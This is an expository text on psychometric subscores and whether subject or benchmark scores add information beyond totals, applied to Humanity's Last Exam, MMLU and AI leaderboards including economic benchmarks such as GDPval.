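Critics objected that augmented subscores may no longer measure the subjects they are named after. Skorupski and Carvajal found that the augmented subscores on a large state test correlated with one another at 0.97 or more. Students ranked in nearly the same order in every subject, which leaves a teacher with little to act on. Stone and colleagues raised a similar concern about an eighth-grade mathematics test.

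Haberman, Sinharay and Wainer replied that the tests were at fault. None of the raw subscores on either test had added value, so there were no useful profiles for augmentation to remove. On the Swedish admission test, augmentation raised the average correlation between subtests from 0.55 to 0.79, which still left room for real differences. They also split a 200-item achievement exam into two parallel halves. For one subject, the raw subscore on the first half correlated at 0.85 with the raw subscore on the second half, while the augmented subscore on the first half correlated at 0.88 with that same raw subscore. If augmentation had made the subscore measure something else, it should have predicted the original subject less well.

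This is a good answer to the charge that augmented scores are less accurate. It is less satisfying for an examinee whose abilities really are uneven, because the formula pulls their scores toward the group's usual pattern. Augmentation can also seem unfair. If a second candidate also scores 12 in mathematics but only 60 in total, their augmented mathematics score is 12.8, compared with 14.4 for the first, although both answered the same number of mathematics items correctly. Sinharay and colleagues compare this to car insurance, where the price depends on education and marital status as well as driving record. The comparison is apt, but many drivers object to that pricing too. A tutor deciding what to teach should probably use the more accurate estimate, but a licensing board that fails the second candidate in mathematics would have to explain why the candidate's science answers counted.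 Edwards, who otherwise admires the 2024 book on subscores by Haberman, Sinharay, Feinberg and Wainer, wished it had said more about this trade-off between reliability and subject-specific scores.

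## Subject scores in Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU

Two of the best-known AI benchmarks sort their items by academic subject. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 much harder items and eight subject labels. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced HLE in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because AI models had passed 90% on MMLU, which made them hard to tell apart. Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the items, and the organisers kept only those that the AI models of the time could not reliably answer.

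People often take a lead in HLE mathematics or chemistry as a sign that an AI model is better at that subject. In a July 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues tested whether HLE's eight subject labels correspond to separate abilities. They gave 37 AI models every multiple-choice HLE item that needs no image. Safety filters, failed connections and empty outputs left eight models with too few usable answers, so the analysis covers the other 29 models on the 428 items described earlier.

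### Four statistics and a simulated baseline

Factor analysis would be the usual method here, but it needs reliable correlations between every pair of items, and 29 AI models are too few to estimate these for 428 items. The researchers instead used four statistics that work with so few models.

Domain R-squared measures how strongly items from the same subject cluster together. Each item has a pattern of 29 right or wrong answers, one per AI model, and two items are close if the same models get them right. The researchers reduced these patterns to their first three principal components and calculated what share of the variance in those components the subject labels explain. If chemistry items formed one cluster and history items another, the share would be large.

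To calculate the residual difference, the researchers started with a two-parameter IRT model with a single ability. Under this model, any two items should correlate somewhat because both depend on that ability. The researchers subtracted this expected correlation from the actual one for every pair of items. If chemistry is a separate ability, more correlation should remain between two chemistry items than between a chemistry item and a history item. The residual difference is the gap in remaining correlation between same-subject and different-subject pairs, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

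The other two statistics compare AI models' results across subjects. The first is the smallest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability, among the four subjects with at least 50 items. The second is the median correlation between the models' accuracy rankings in two subjects, across all 28 pairs of the eight subjects.

The researchers compared all four statistics with the simulated one-ability datasets described earlier. Even meaningless subject labels explain a little variance by chance, so domain R-squared needs this baseline as much as the correlations do. The simulated items had the same estimated difficulties and discriminations as the real ones. The researchers counted a result as evidence of separate abilities only if fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets produced one as extreme. The simulated data had nearly the same split-half reliability as the real data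 (0.95 against 0.96), a measure based on the correlation between two halves of the test.

In the datasets simulated with separate abilities, the subjects were split into two or three blocks, with one ability for each block. In the two-block version, one ability covered mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering and chemistry, and the other covered the remaining subjects. The last three columns of the table give the detection rates for different correlations between the abilities, shown as a range where the two-block and three-block versions differ.

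| Statistic | Real HLE data | Average with one ability | Percentile among one-ability datasets | Detected at 0.9 | Detected at 0.8 | Detected at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain R-squared | 0.035 | 0.031 | 75th | 33–37% | 79% | 100% |
| Residual difference (d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 65th | 26–37% | 55–72% | 84–97% |
| Smallest subject-to-total correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36th | 9–12% | 17–21% | 74–85% |
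| Median correlation between subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6th | 13–14% | 26–31% | 80–97% |

Domain R-squared and the residual difference would be evidence of separate abilities if they were above the 95th percentile, but neither is close. The two correlations would be evidence if they were below the 5th percentile. The subject-to-total correlation is typical of a test of one ability, but the median correlation between subjects is far too low for such a test.

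### What the mixed verdict supports

Of the three null results, the one for domain R-squared is the most informative, because that statistic would usually have detected blocks of subjects that correlate at 0.8 or lower, though not at 0.9. The subject-to-total correlation is weak evidence either way, and it ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 when the researchers changed the random starting point of the fitting procedure.

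In an earlier version of their study, which had no simulated baseline, Sharma and colleagues took subject-to-total correlations of 0.81 and above as a sign that the subject scores were nearly redundant. After adding the simulation, they treated these correlations as weak evidence of redundancy, because either a single ability or several moderately distinct abilities would produce them.

The earlier version also reported that a general factor accounted for 99.8% of the common variance, a figure the July paper leaves out. The formula used only the discriminations from an IRT model with one ability, so it could not detect a second. Its result also approaches 100% on any long test. Even 428 items with weak loadings of 0.3 on the general factor would give about 98%.

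The remaining result is the correlation of 0.43 between subjects. Only 0.6% of the one-ability datasets had a lower correlation, which is hard to attribute to chance even after allowing for four tests. By itself, this result would suggest abilities that correlate at about 0.5 or 0.6. But if two or three blocks of subjects were that distinct, domain R-squared would almost certainly have detected them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities, although AI models' rankings shift from subject to subject more than a single ability would explain.

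This could happen, for example, if one or two small subjects differ from the rest. The detection rates don't apply to that pattern, because the simulated abilities cover blocks of subjects. A few such subjects could change many of the 28 rankings while hardly affecting the clustering of 428 items.

The other possibility is that the real rankings differ across subjects mainly because so many of the AI models are nearly tied, rather than because of the subjects themselves. The simulation drew abilities from a bell-shaped distribution with the same average and spread as the real estimates. The middle 80% of the real AI models are close together, between −1.14 and −0.26 on the ability scale, while GPT-4o is far below them at about −1.8 and two or three AI models are above 0. If these outliers produce much of the spread, the simulated AI models in the middle are further apart than the real ones,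 so their rankings agree more across subjects.

So the study gives no good reason to interpret an AI model's HLE profile as a set of separate skills, and it makes large differences between the broad blocks unlikely. It doesn't establish that HLE measures only one thing. Repeating the analysis with 36 AI models doesn't settle the matter either. Domain R-squared rose to 0.043, just above the cut-off of 0.042 for 29 AI models, but the researchers did not simulate a new baseline for 36.

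### How distinct an HLE subject would have to be

Sharma and colleagues did not apply Haberman's criterion, which requires a subscore to predict its own true score better than the total score does. The rough calculation below uses their figures but is not one of their results.

The total on the 428 items has a reliability of 0.96. Chemistry has 22 of those items, about 0.051 of the test, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives a chemistry subscore a reliability of

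$$\frac{0.051 \times 0.96}{1 + (0.051 - 1)\times 0.96} \approx 0.55$$

To add value, this reliability has to exceed 0.96 times the squared correlation between true chemistry ability and the true total. The correlation therefore has to be below

$$\sqrt{0.55 / 0.96} \approx 0.76$$

The same calculation for mathematics, which has 78 items, gives a reliability of about 0.81 and a limit of about 0.92. The table adds four other subjects.

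| Subject | Items | Predicted reliability of the subscore | Adds value if its true correlation with the total is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 18 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Physics | 26 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Humanities and social science | 71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Biology and medicine | 122 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The calculation assumes that each subject's items behave like average items from the whole set, which is only partly true. The median discrimination is 1.49 overall but only 0.77 in engineering, so the reliability of the engineering subscore is probably even lower than 0.50. Computer science items, with a median of 2.63, separate the AI models better than average. The calculation also slightly underestimates the reliability of the subscore for any subject that really is distinct, because that subject's items would correlate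 more strongly with one another than with the rest of the test.

To add value, the engineering, chemistry and physics subscores would need true correlations below 0.8 with a total that includes their own items. The simulation makes such large differences unlikely for broad blocks of subjects, though it can't rule them out for a single small subject. On present evidence, these three subscores probably add nothing on this set of items. For mathematics, humanities and biology, the correlations would need to be below limits between 0.91 and 0.95. The study could not reliably detect differences that small, so these subscores may or may not add value.

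The chemistry subscore does poorly largely because the study included few chemistry items. The full HLE has roughly 175 chemistry items, about 7% of its 2,500. If the rest of the benchmark behaved like the multiple-choice part, a chemistry subscore from all of HLE would have a reliability of about 0.9, and it would add value over the total if its true correlation with the total were below about 0.95. Checking that condition would require analyzing the full benchmark with a larger pool of models.

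### Little precision at the top

A reliability of 0.96 describes the whole pool, which includes weak AI models as well as strong ones. Buyers usually compare only the strongest. IRT has a measure of precision at each level of ability $\theta$, called the test information function:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_j a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,[1 - P_j(\theta)]$$

Here $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance that an AI model with ability $\theta$ answers item $j$ correctly, and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information $I(\theta)$, so the error doubles when the information falls to a quarter. An item contributes the most information when the model has a one-half chance of answering it correctly. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 contributes 0.56 when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, but only 0.10 when the model's ability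 is two units higher.

On the HLE items, Sharma and colleagues found that information peaks at an ability of −0.35, near most of the pool, and falls sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest AI models are. The test measures strong models poorly despite being so hard, partly because the hardest items tend to have low discriminations, so getting one right is weaker evidence of a model's ability. Engineering, for example, has 69% of its information above an ability of 0, against about 41% for mathematics and for humanities, but it has only 18 items, and they discriminate poorly.

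The choice of item pool also causes some of the drop at the top. The calculation leaves out the 85 items that every AI model failed, because an item's difficulty and discrimination can't be estimated when every model gets it wrong. Some of those items may well separate stronger AI models from one another.

Newer AI models score well above this pool, which averaged 17% accuracy on the items. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. The gap of 0.6 points is about 15 of 2,500 items. Spread over eight subjects, that lead gives little basis for comparing the two AI models in chemistry or engineering. Researchers would have to refit the IRT model with AI models this strong to learn how precisely HLE measures them.

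### What the multiple-choice items leave out

The 513 items the researchers started with are about a fifth of HLE. Mathematics makes up 41% of the full benchmark but 18% of the 428 items, while biology and medicine rises from 11% to 29%. About three quarters of HLE's items ask for a short answer instead of offering options. When there are options, an AI model can sometimes find the right one by eliminating the others, which would help it in every subject and make its subject scores more alike. A profile based on short-answer items could vary more across subjects, or it could be just as flat.

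The study also looked only for abilities that follow the subject labels. AI models might differ in how well they carry out long calculations and in how many obscure facts they know. Physics, chemistry and biology all have items of both kinds, so neither ability would make a single subject stand out. Statistics that compare subjects would miss these differences, however large they were.

Errors in the answer key are a further problem, and they vary by subject. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 items using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final review by its own experts. It accepted 668 items as released, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Among the items that failed the first check, the official answer was wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could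 not settle about two thirds to three quarters of the answers. This is partly because these answers are hard to verify, so it doesn't mean the keys in those subjects are worse.

Eight leading AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had a faulty question or answer. A wrong answer key takes a point away from a model that solves the item and may give one to a model that makes the same mistake as the item's writer. If one subject has more wrong keys than another, its scores will be too low for every model, and furthest below true ability for the models that know the subject best. A low biology score, for example, could partly reflect errors in the biology answer key.

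### Science and everything else in MMLU

MMLU is easier than HLE, but thousands of AI models have been tested on it, and the company Hugging Face released their answers to each item through its public leaderboard. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used 1,000 of these models to compare two broad groups of subjects. One group is the 19 subjects, with 3,153 items, that MMLU's designers class as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The other is the remaining 38 subjects, with 10,889 items.

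Paquin and Jain found a disattenuated correlation of 0.977 (interval 0.974 to 0.980) between STEM and non-STEM scores, using equal numbers of items from each group. A two-ability IRT model gave a similar correlation of 0.965. The correlation is very high but clearly below 1. The HLE study had only 29 AI models, too few to distinguish a correlation this high from 1.

They also hid 5% of the answers and found that a statistical model with two abilities predicted them better than a model with one, by a margin far larger than chance would explain. But the log-likelihood improved by 243.6 over about 704,000 hidden answers, or 0.0003 per answer. On average, the two-ability model gave each actual answer a probability about 0.03% higher in relative terms. With a large dataset, researchers can show that a second ability exists even if it barely helps predict individual answers.

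A STEM subscore could still pass Haberman's criterion, because it has so many items. If scores in the two groups have the same spread, the true STEM score correlates at about 0.986 with the true total, and the subscore passes once its reliability exceeds roughly 0.97. With 3,153 items and a pool of AI models this varied, it should be that reliable. But most readers would learn very little from it, because 83.5% of the AI models had STEM and non-STEM abilities within 0.25 of each other, on a scale where each ability has a standard deviation of 1. The total is misleading for exceptions such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 higher than its non-STEM ability.

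Paquin and Jain emphasise a more practical result, that 22% of the 50 AI models with the highest MMLU totals were not in the top 50 for STEM. When they replaced the STEM items with the same number of items chosen at random, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out, which is not reliably different from 22%. With random groups of 19 whole subjects, the figure was 22.4%. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that STEM therefore does no better than an arbitrary group of subjects, but they still treat the 22% as a disadvantage for people who choose a model for scientific work by its total. The disadvantage is real in that the total is an imperfect guide to any 19 subjects, but it is not evidence that STEM is a separate ability.

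Their broader claim is that the MMLU total mostly measures recall of facts and gives too little weight to reasoning. The evidence is indirect and gives only weak support for renaming the STEM and non-STEM groups "reasoning" and "recall". They calculated nine features from the wording of each item, such as the depth of its logical structure and the density of names. Together these explained only about 3% of the variation in difficulty on items not used in the fitting, while an item's subject explained about 14%. After their strictest corrections, only the density of names clearly affected difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects.

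### MMLU subject by subject

The STEM label groups college biology with abstract algebra. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) separates them in a reanalysis that estimates the ability of 4,272 AI models from the same leaderboard in each of 56 MMLU subjects. It leaves out the 57th subject, "miscellaneous", because the items in it have too little in common. The subjects range from 91 items in college physics to 1,534 in professional law, with a median of 173.

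Their method borrows strength across subjects, much as augmented subscores do. For each subject $t$, it fits a two-parameter IRT model in which every AI model has its own ability in that subject. It also estimates a general dimension, defined as the set of abilities that is on average closest to those in all the subjects. The estimates minimise

$$\sum_t \frac{L_t}{J_t} + \lambda \sum_t \sin(\theta_G, \theta_t)$$

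$L_t$ measures how badly the estimates fit the answers in subject $t$. Dividing it by $J_t$, the number of items, keeps professional law from dominating. The second sum penalizes distance from the general dimension. $\theta_t$ lists all AI models' abilities in the subject, and $\theta_G$ lists their abilities on the general dimension. The sine of the angle between the two lists is 0 if they are identical. Since both lists have an average of 0 and the same spread, a sine of $s$ corresponds to a correlation of $\sqrt{1-s^2}$.

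$\lambda$ controls how much an AI model's estimated ability in one subject depends on its results in the others. At 0, each subject is estimated separately, and the estimates for subjects with few questions are noisy. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, each model's estimated abilities in the 56 subjects converge to a single value, which removes much of the noise but also any real differences between subjects. Xie and colleagues chose a value in between by cross-validation, which means fitting the statistical model on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

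They tested the method on simulated data with 100 AI models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 items each. It estimated subject abilities much more accurately than separate fitting did, however much the simulated subjects differed. It matched complete pooling when the subjects were very similar and clearly beat it when they were less similar. They also proved an upper bound on the error, but the bound depends on the subject furthest from the general dimension. One extreme subject, such as the one in MMLU, is enough to make the bound no better than the one for separate fitting. The case for borrowing information across subjects on MMLU therefore rests more on the simulations than on the theorem.

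The table shows some of the results for MMLU. The third column converts the sine into a correlation.

| Subject | Sine of the angle to the general dimension | Equivalent correlation | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moral disputes | 0.016 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College biology | 0.056 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High school chemistry | 0.104 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
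| Formal logic | 0.252 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Machine learning | 0.319 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| High school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| High school physics | 0.426 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Of the 56 subjects, 45 have a correlation of at least 0.98 with the general dimension. They include nearly all of psychology, history, medicine, law and the social sciences, as well as biology and chemistry. Prehistory, clinical knowledge and nutrition are practically indistinguishable from it. Most of the other 11 subjects involve mathematics or physics. STEM as a whole is close to the rest of MMLU even though college mathematics is not, because STEM also includes subjects such as biology that track the general dimension almost perfectly.

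The labels are a poor guide to which subjects will stand out. Moral disputes and moral scenarios are both about ethics, but moral disputes almost coincides with the general dimension, while moral scenarios is among the subjects furthest from it. Each question in moral scenarios requires a verdict on two short stories at once, so AI models may differ more in how well they handle the format than in their grasp of morality.

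The figures for the subjects closest to the general dimension are less exact than they look, because the penalty pulls every subject toward that dimension and can pull some all the way to it. A sine of 0.000 for professional psychology means that the data didn't support separating it from the general dimension.

Noise, by contrast, makes a subject look more distinct, and the sine does not correct for any noise that remains after borrowing. If true ability in college mathematics matched the general dimension perfectly but the estimates had a reliability of only 0.5, the correlation and the sine would both be 0.71, close to the observed sine of 0.749. This is a serious worry for a subject with about 100 items that these AI models found hard, since many of their correct answers would have been guesses.

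Two findings suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Moral scenarios has 895 items, far too many for noise alone to produce a sine of 0.562. And when Xie and colleagues analysed all the subjects together, college mathematics, high school mathematics, high school physics and college physics departed from the general dimension in the same direction, whereas independent noise would have sent them in different directions. Abstract algebra and college mathematics, however, lay far apart along the next most important direction, a difference that a single MMLU mathematics score would hide.

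Allowing for subject differences also changes the overall ranking. Under complete pooling, 271 AI models fall by more than 1,000 places, from a median rank of 234 to 1,399. These models did especially well on items in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics that complete pooling treats as uninformative. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the differences between subjects matter.

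The top of the ranking calls for caution. Seventeen of the first 20 places go to one series of closely related AI models whose results leaderboard users had already questioned, and the authors set aside the possibility that MMLU items had leaked into the training data. An AI model that had seen the answers in some subjects would also have uneven scores across subjects, and item response theory (IRT) can't distinguish that from skill.

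The pool also has less variety than its size suggests. About 98% of the 4,272 AI models are community-made versions of a fairly small set of originals, and half of those with a recorded size have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. In their smaller sample from the same leaderboard, Paquin and Jain counted only 50 combinations of base family and size among 1,000 AI models. The results are most useful to someone choosing among small open AI models of that generation. For work in history or medicine, the total would serve almost as well as the subject score, but for mathematics the separate subject scores would be worth checking. Leading AI models now answer more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly, and their strengths may not differ in the same subjects.

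## Economic benchmarks on a general leaderboard

On a leaderboard, each subscore is the score on a whole benchmark, and the total is an index that averages them. Some leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. One of these, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations. A company choosing an AI model for office work will probably look at the GDPval column first, but that only makes sense if the column provides information that the overall index doesn't.

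### One large factor and a disputed number of small ones

Factor analyses of leaderboards usually find one dominant factor. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 AI models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Most later studies put the figure between 70% and 90%, although they measure it in different ways.

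Researchers agree much less on how many other factors there are. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three factors across 29 AI models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* kept one for 156 AI models. Kearns kept five for 4,395 AI models on 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Maimon and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight for 60 AI models on 44 benchmarks.

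Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, along with a threshold for the variance explained. The others used parallel analysis, which is stricter in small samples. With Kearns's 4,395 rows, even a modest factor stands out from random data. Choosing the number of factors by how well they predict scores can give another answer. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance and parallel analysis allows up to three. However, two factors or more than three sometimes predicted better.

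A dominant factor can also leave real differences between benchmarks unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a single factor to 3,792 AI models' scores on six benchmarks. Every benchmark loaded highly on it, from 0.65 to nearly 1, but the fit was poor. The root mean square error of approximation, which measures how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones, was 0.304, well above the usual limit of 0.08. MMLU and a test of grade-school mathematics were more closely related than one factor could explain, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics. After accounting for the factor, a test of common sense and a test of resistance to popular misconceptions had a correlation of −0.56.

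*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using item-level answers from more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. The researchers preferred a bifactor structure, in which each item depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone and fitted the correlations better than six unrelated factors. The general factor rose strongly with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly changed with size but rose sharply in AI models tuned to follow instructions. Developers had improved the IFEval score without a matching gain in general ability. But the benchmark labels are only a partial guide to the specific factors, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random.

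### Do the economic benchmarks form their own factor?

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks have a factor of their own, using the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each one AI model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Three of the four economic benchmarks limited the sample because they had scores for only 112 to 121 configurations. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their pass marks before analysing the data.

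The first step was to adjust for release date, because overall progress inflates the correlations between benchmarks. For each benchmark $j$, Zhu fitted a straight line to the standardised scores $z_j$:

$$z_j = \beta_{0j} + \beta_{1j}\, d + r_j$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $r_j$ is the residual, which shows how much better or worse an AI model did than its release date predicts. Zhu then reran the factor analysis on the residuals. The general factor would mostly disappear if it were only a shared time trend, and would stay the same if it had nothing to do with time.

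Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment. In the unadjusted data, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Because there was no separate factor for the economic benchmarks, Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

Zhu also extracted three factors to see whether an economic group would appear, although none of the usual rules supported that many. The table shows how strongly each benchmark loads on the first of the three after the date adjustment. Loadings can slightly exceed 1 when factors correlate, as these do.

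| Benchmark | What it tests | Economic? | Loading on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Completing tasks on a computer's command line | Yes | 1.01 |
| GDPval | Quality of professional work | Yes | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Hard coding tasks on the command line | No | 0.82 |
| AA-Omniscience | Broad knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers | No | 0.69 |
| τ³-Banking | Multi-step banking workflows | Yes | 0.54 |
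| τ²-Bench | Using software tools to help a simulated user | Yes | 0.50 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | No | 0.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | No | 0.32 |
| SciCode | Research-level scientific coding | No | 0.26 |
| CritPt | Frontier physics problems | No | 0.02 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | No | 0.01 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | No | −0.13 |

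All four economic benchmarks load on this factor by at least 0.40, the minimum Zhu set. But Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience load on it more strongly than the two τ benchmarks. Zhu's original plan counted Terminal-Bench Hard as economic, but the final study moved it to scientific coding. AA-Omniscience tests knowledge, so even this factor doesn't cleanly separate economic work from everything else. The loadings are also imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench.

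### How much of the general factor is release date?

The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the date adjustment. This result also comes from the three-factor version, which Zhu had to use because a single factor accounts for 100% of common variance by definition. The drop of 14.9 points is just short of the 15 that Zhu had set as the pass mark, and its wide interval includes zero.

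Zhu based that mark on a misreading of Kearns, taking the drop in the first factor's share from 72% to 41% to be the effect of adjusting for model size. The 41% came from a different statistical model, which also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and to stretch differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The transformed scores gave nearly the same three largest shares without model size (41%, 37% and 14%) as with it (41%, 36% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns argues instead that including model size shows that factor to be illusory.

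Zhu's 74.5% is fragile too. It rises to 90.2% after removing seven of the 96 rows so that each distinct AI model has only one, and to 91.8% with a transformation similar to Kearns's. This is probably because the three-factor method split the general dimension between two factors. The second factor accounts for 2.34 units of variance, where one unit is the variance of one benchmark. Apart from the general dimension, no direction in the data has more than 0.91 units, so the second factor must include part of the general dimension. The first principal component avoids this problem and accounts for 79.4% of the total variance.

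Krakauer applied a similar date adjustment to principal components. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still kept only that component. The study is small, but together with Zhu's results it suggests that release date explains a modest part of the general factor. AI models released at about the same time still tend to be strong or weak across benchmarks.

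### Predicting a hidden benchmark

In a second test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one overall index does. For GDPval, for example, Zhu removed its column and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu extracted three factors from the other 11 benchmarks and fitted a regression to predict GDPval from them, then used it to predict the fifth group's GDPval scores. Zhu repeated this with each group held out in turn, so every prediction came from a regression that had not used that configuration's data. Zhu did the same for the other three economic benchmarks.

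The table compares sets of predictors, with results averaged over the four economic benchmarks. R-squared is the share of variance in the hidden scores that the predictions explain. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark. Each row uses whichever of four regression methods worked best.

| Predictors | R-squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
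| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Mean of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First factor only | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors plus details of the AI model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

The main result is that the mean squared error (the square of the typical error) falls from about 0.225 with the mean index to about 0.187 with three factors, a reduction of 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055). Using one row for each distinct AI model gives nearly the same reduction, 0.038, so the result doesn't depend on duplicates. The reduction is reliably above zero for GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking, but not for τ²-Bench.

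The baseline in this comparison is the mean index. Zhu's description of the method at one point names the first factor instead. That would have made the three factors look far better, with a reduction of about 0.71, but the first factor would have been a poor baseline. If one factor dominates the leaderboard, a good estimate of it should predict about as well as the mean, and its R-squared of 0.110 suggests that the method estimated it badly. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction.

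The result also depends on the type of regression. Zhu's main method was ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting. Elastic net, another linear method, reduced the squared error by almost the same amount, 0.036. The other two methods use decision trees, which group the AI models by score thresholds and predict an average for each group. With these methods, three factors did worse than the mean index on all four economic benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

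The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate even with the mean index, and 96 configurations is a small sample for learning thresholds on three factors. But Zhu's plan did not specify a regression method, and the linear gain is small. The typical error falls by about 9%, from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, which would rarely change a buyer's choice.

### Why the two tests can disagree

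The structural test found no economic factor, while the predictive test found that several factors beat one index. These results are compatible, partly because the tests have very different thresholds. Parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if it explained more variance than 1.57 benchmarks (an eigenvalue above 1.57). The second dimension had an eigenvalue of 0.91, or 7.6% of the total variance, so it could be real and still fail the test. The predictive test only requires an improvement that is reliably above zero, which even a small dimension can produce if it is related to the hidden benchmark.

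The tests also measure different things. The structural test is about the economic benchmarks as a group, while the predictive test checks whether one average of the other 11 benchmarks captures everything in them that helps predict the hidden one. Any structure the average misses can improve the prediction, even if it is unrelated to economic work.

Each factor score is a weighted sum of the 11 benchmark scores, so a linear regression on the factor scores also predicts with a weighted sum of the 11. The mean index weights all 11 equally. The factors can therefore predict better just by giving more weight to the benchmarks most like the hidden one. For example, when Terminal-Bench v2.1 is hidden, Terminal-Bench Hard is still among the predictors.

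Unequal weights can help even if a single ability drives every score. For example, six of the 11 benchmarks might correlate with that ability at 0.95 and the other five at 0.70. If the hidden benchmark also correlates with it at 0.95, the best weights would reduce the squared error by about 0.017 compared with a plain mean, which is nearly half of Zhu's 0.037. Running the same test on simulated data with one ability, as Sharma and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam, would show how much of the gain needs another explanation.

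Whatever its source, the structure also appears outside the economic benchmarks. Zhu ran the same test on the other eight benchmarks, and three factors beat the mean index on seven of them. The average reduction was 0.048, slightly larger than for the economic ones. Zhu concludes that this justifies reporting all the benchmarks separately, and recommends that benchmark builders use both tests on new benchmarks. But the predictive test would screen out few benchmarks, since 11 of the 12 here showed a gain.

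### What would show that an economic column adds information

Another problem with the predictive test is that it measures how well the other benchmarks predict GDPval, while a buyer needs to know how much GDPval adds to them. The more accurately they predict GDPval, the less a buyer gains by looking at it. Three factors explain 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, which leaves at most 12% for GDPval to add, and some of that is noise.

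A benchmark whose scores are hard to predict from other benchmarks may add information, or it may just be noisy. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) predicted AI agents' scores on each of 54 benchmark metrics from their scores on the others, typically to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. It interprets low error as a sign of redundancy and high error as a sign of unique signal. But a column of random numbers would also have a high error, and it would be useless to a buyer.

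Haberman's criterion separates the two possibilities by including reliability. The following rough calculation applies it to Zhu's figures and is not one of Zhu's results. Let $r$ be the reliability of the GDPval column. The other benchmarks predict observed GDPval scores with an R-squared of 0.88, so they predict true scores with an R-squared of $0.88/r$, because no predictor can explain the noise. The GDPval column itself predicts its true scores with an R-squared of $r$. It is therefore the better guide if

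$$r > \frac{0.88}{r}, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \sqrt{0.88} \approx 0.94$$

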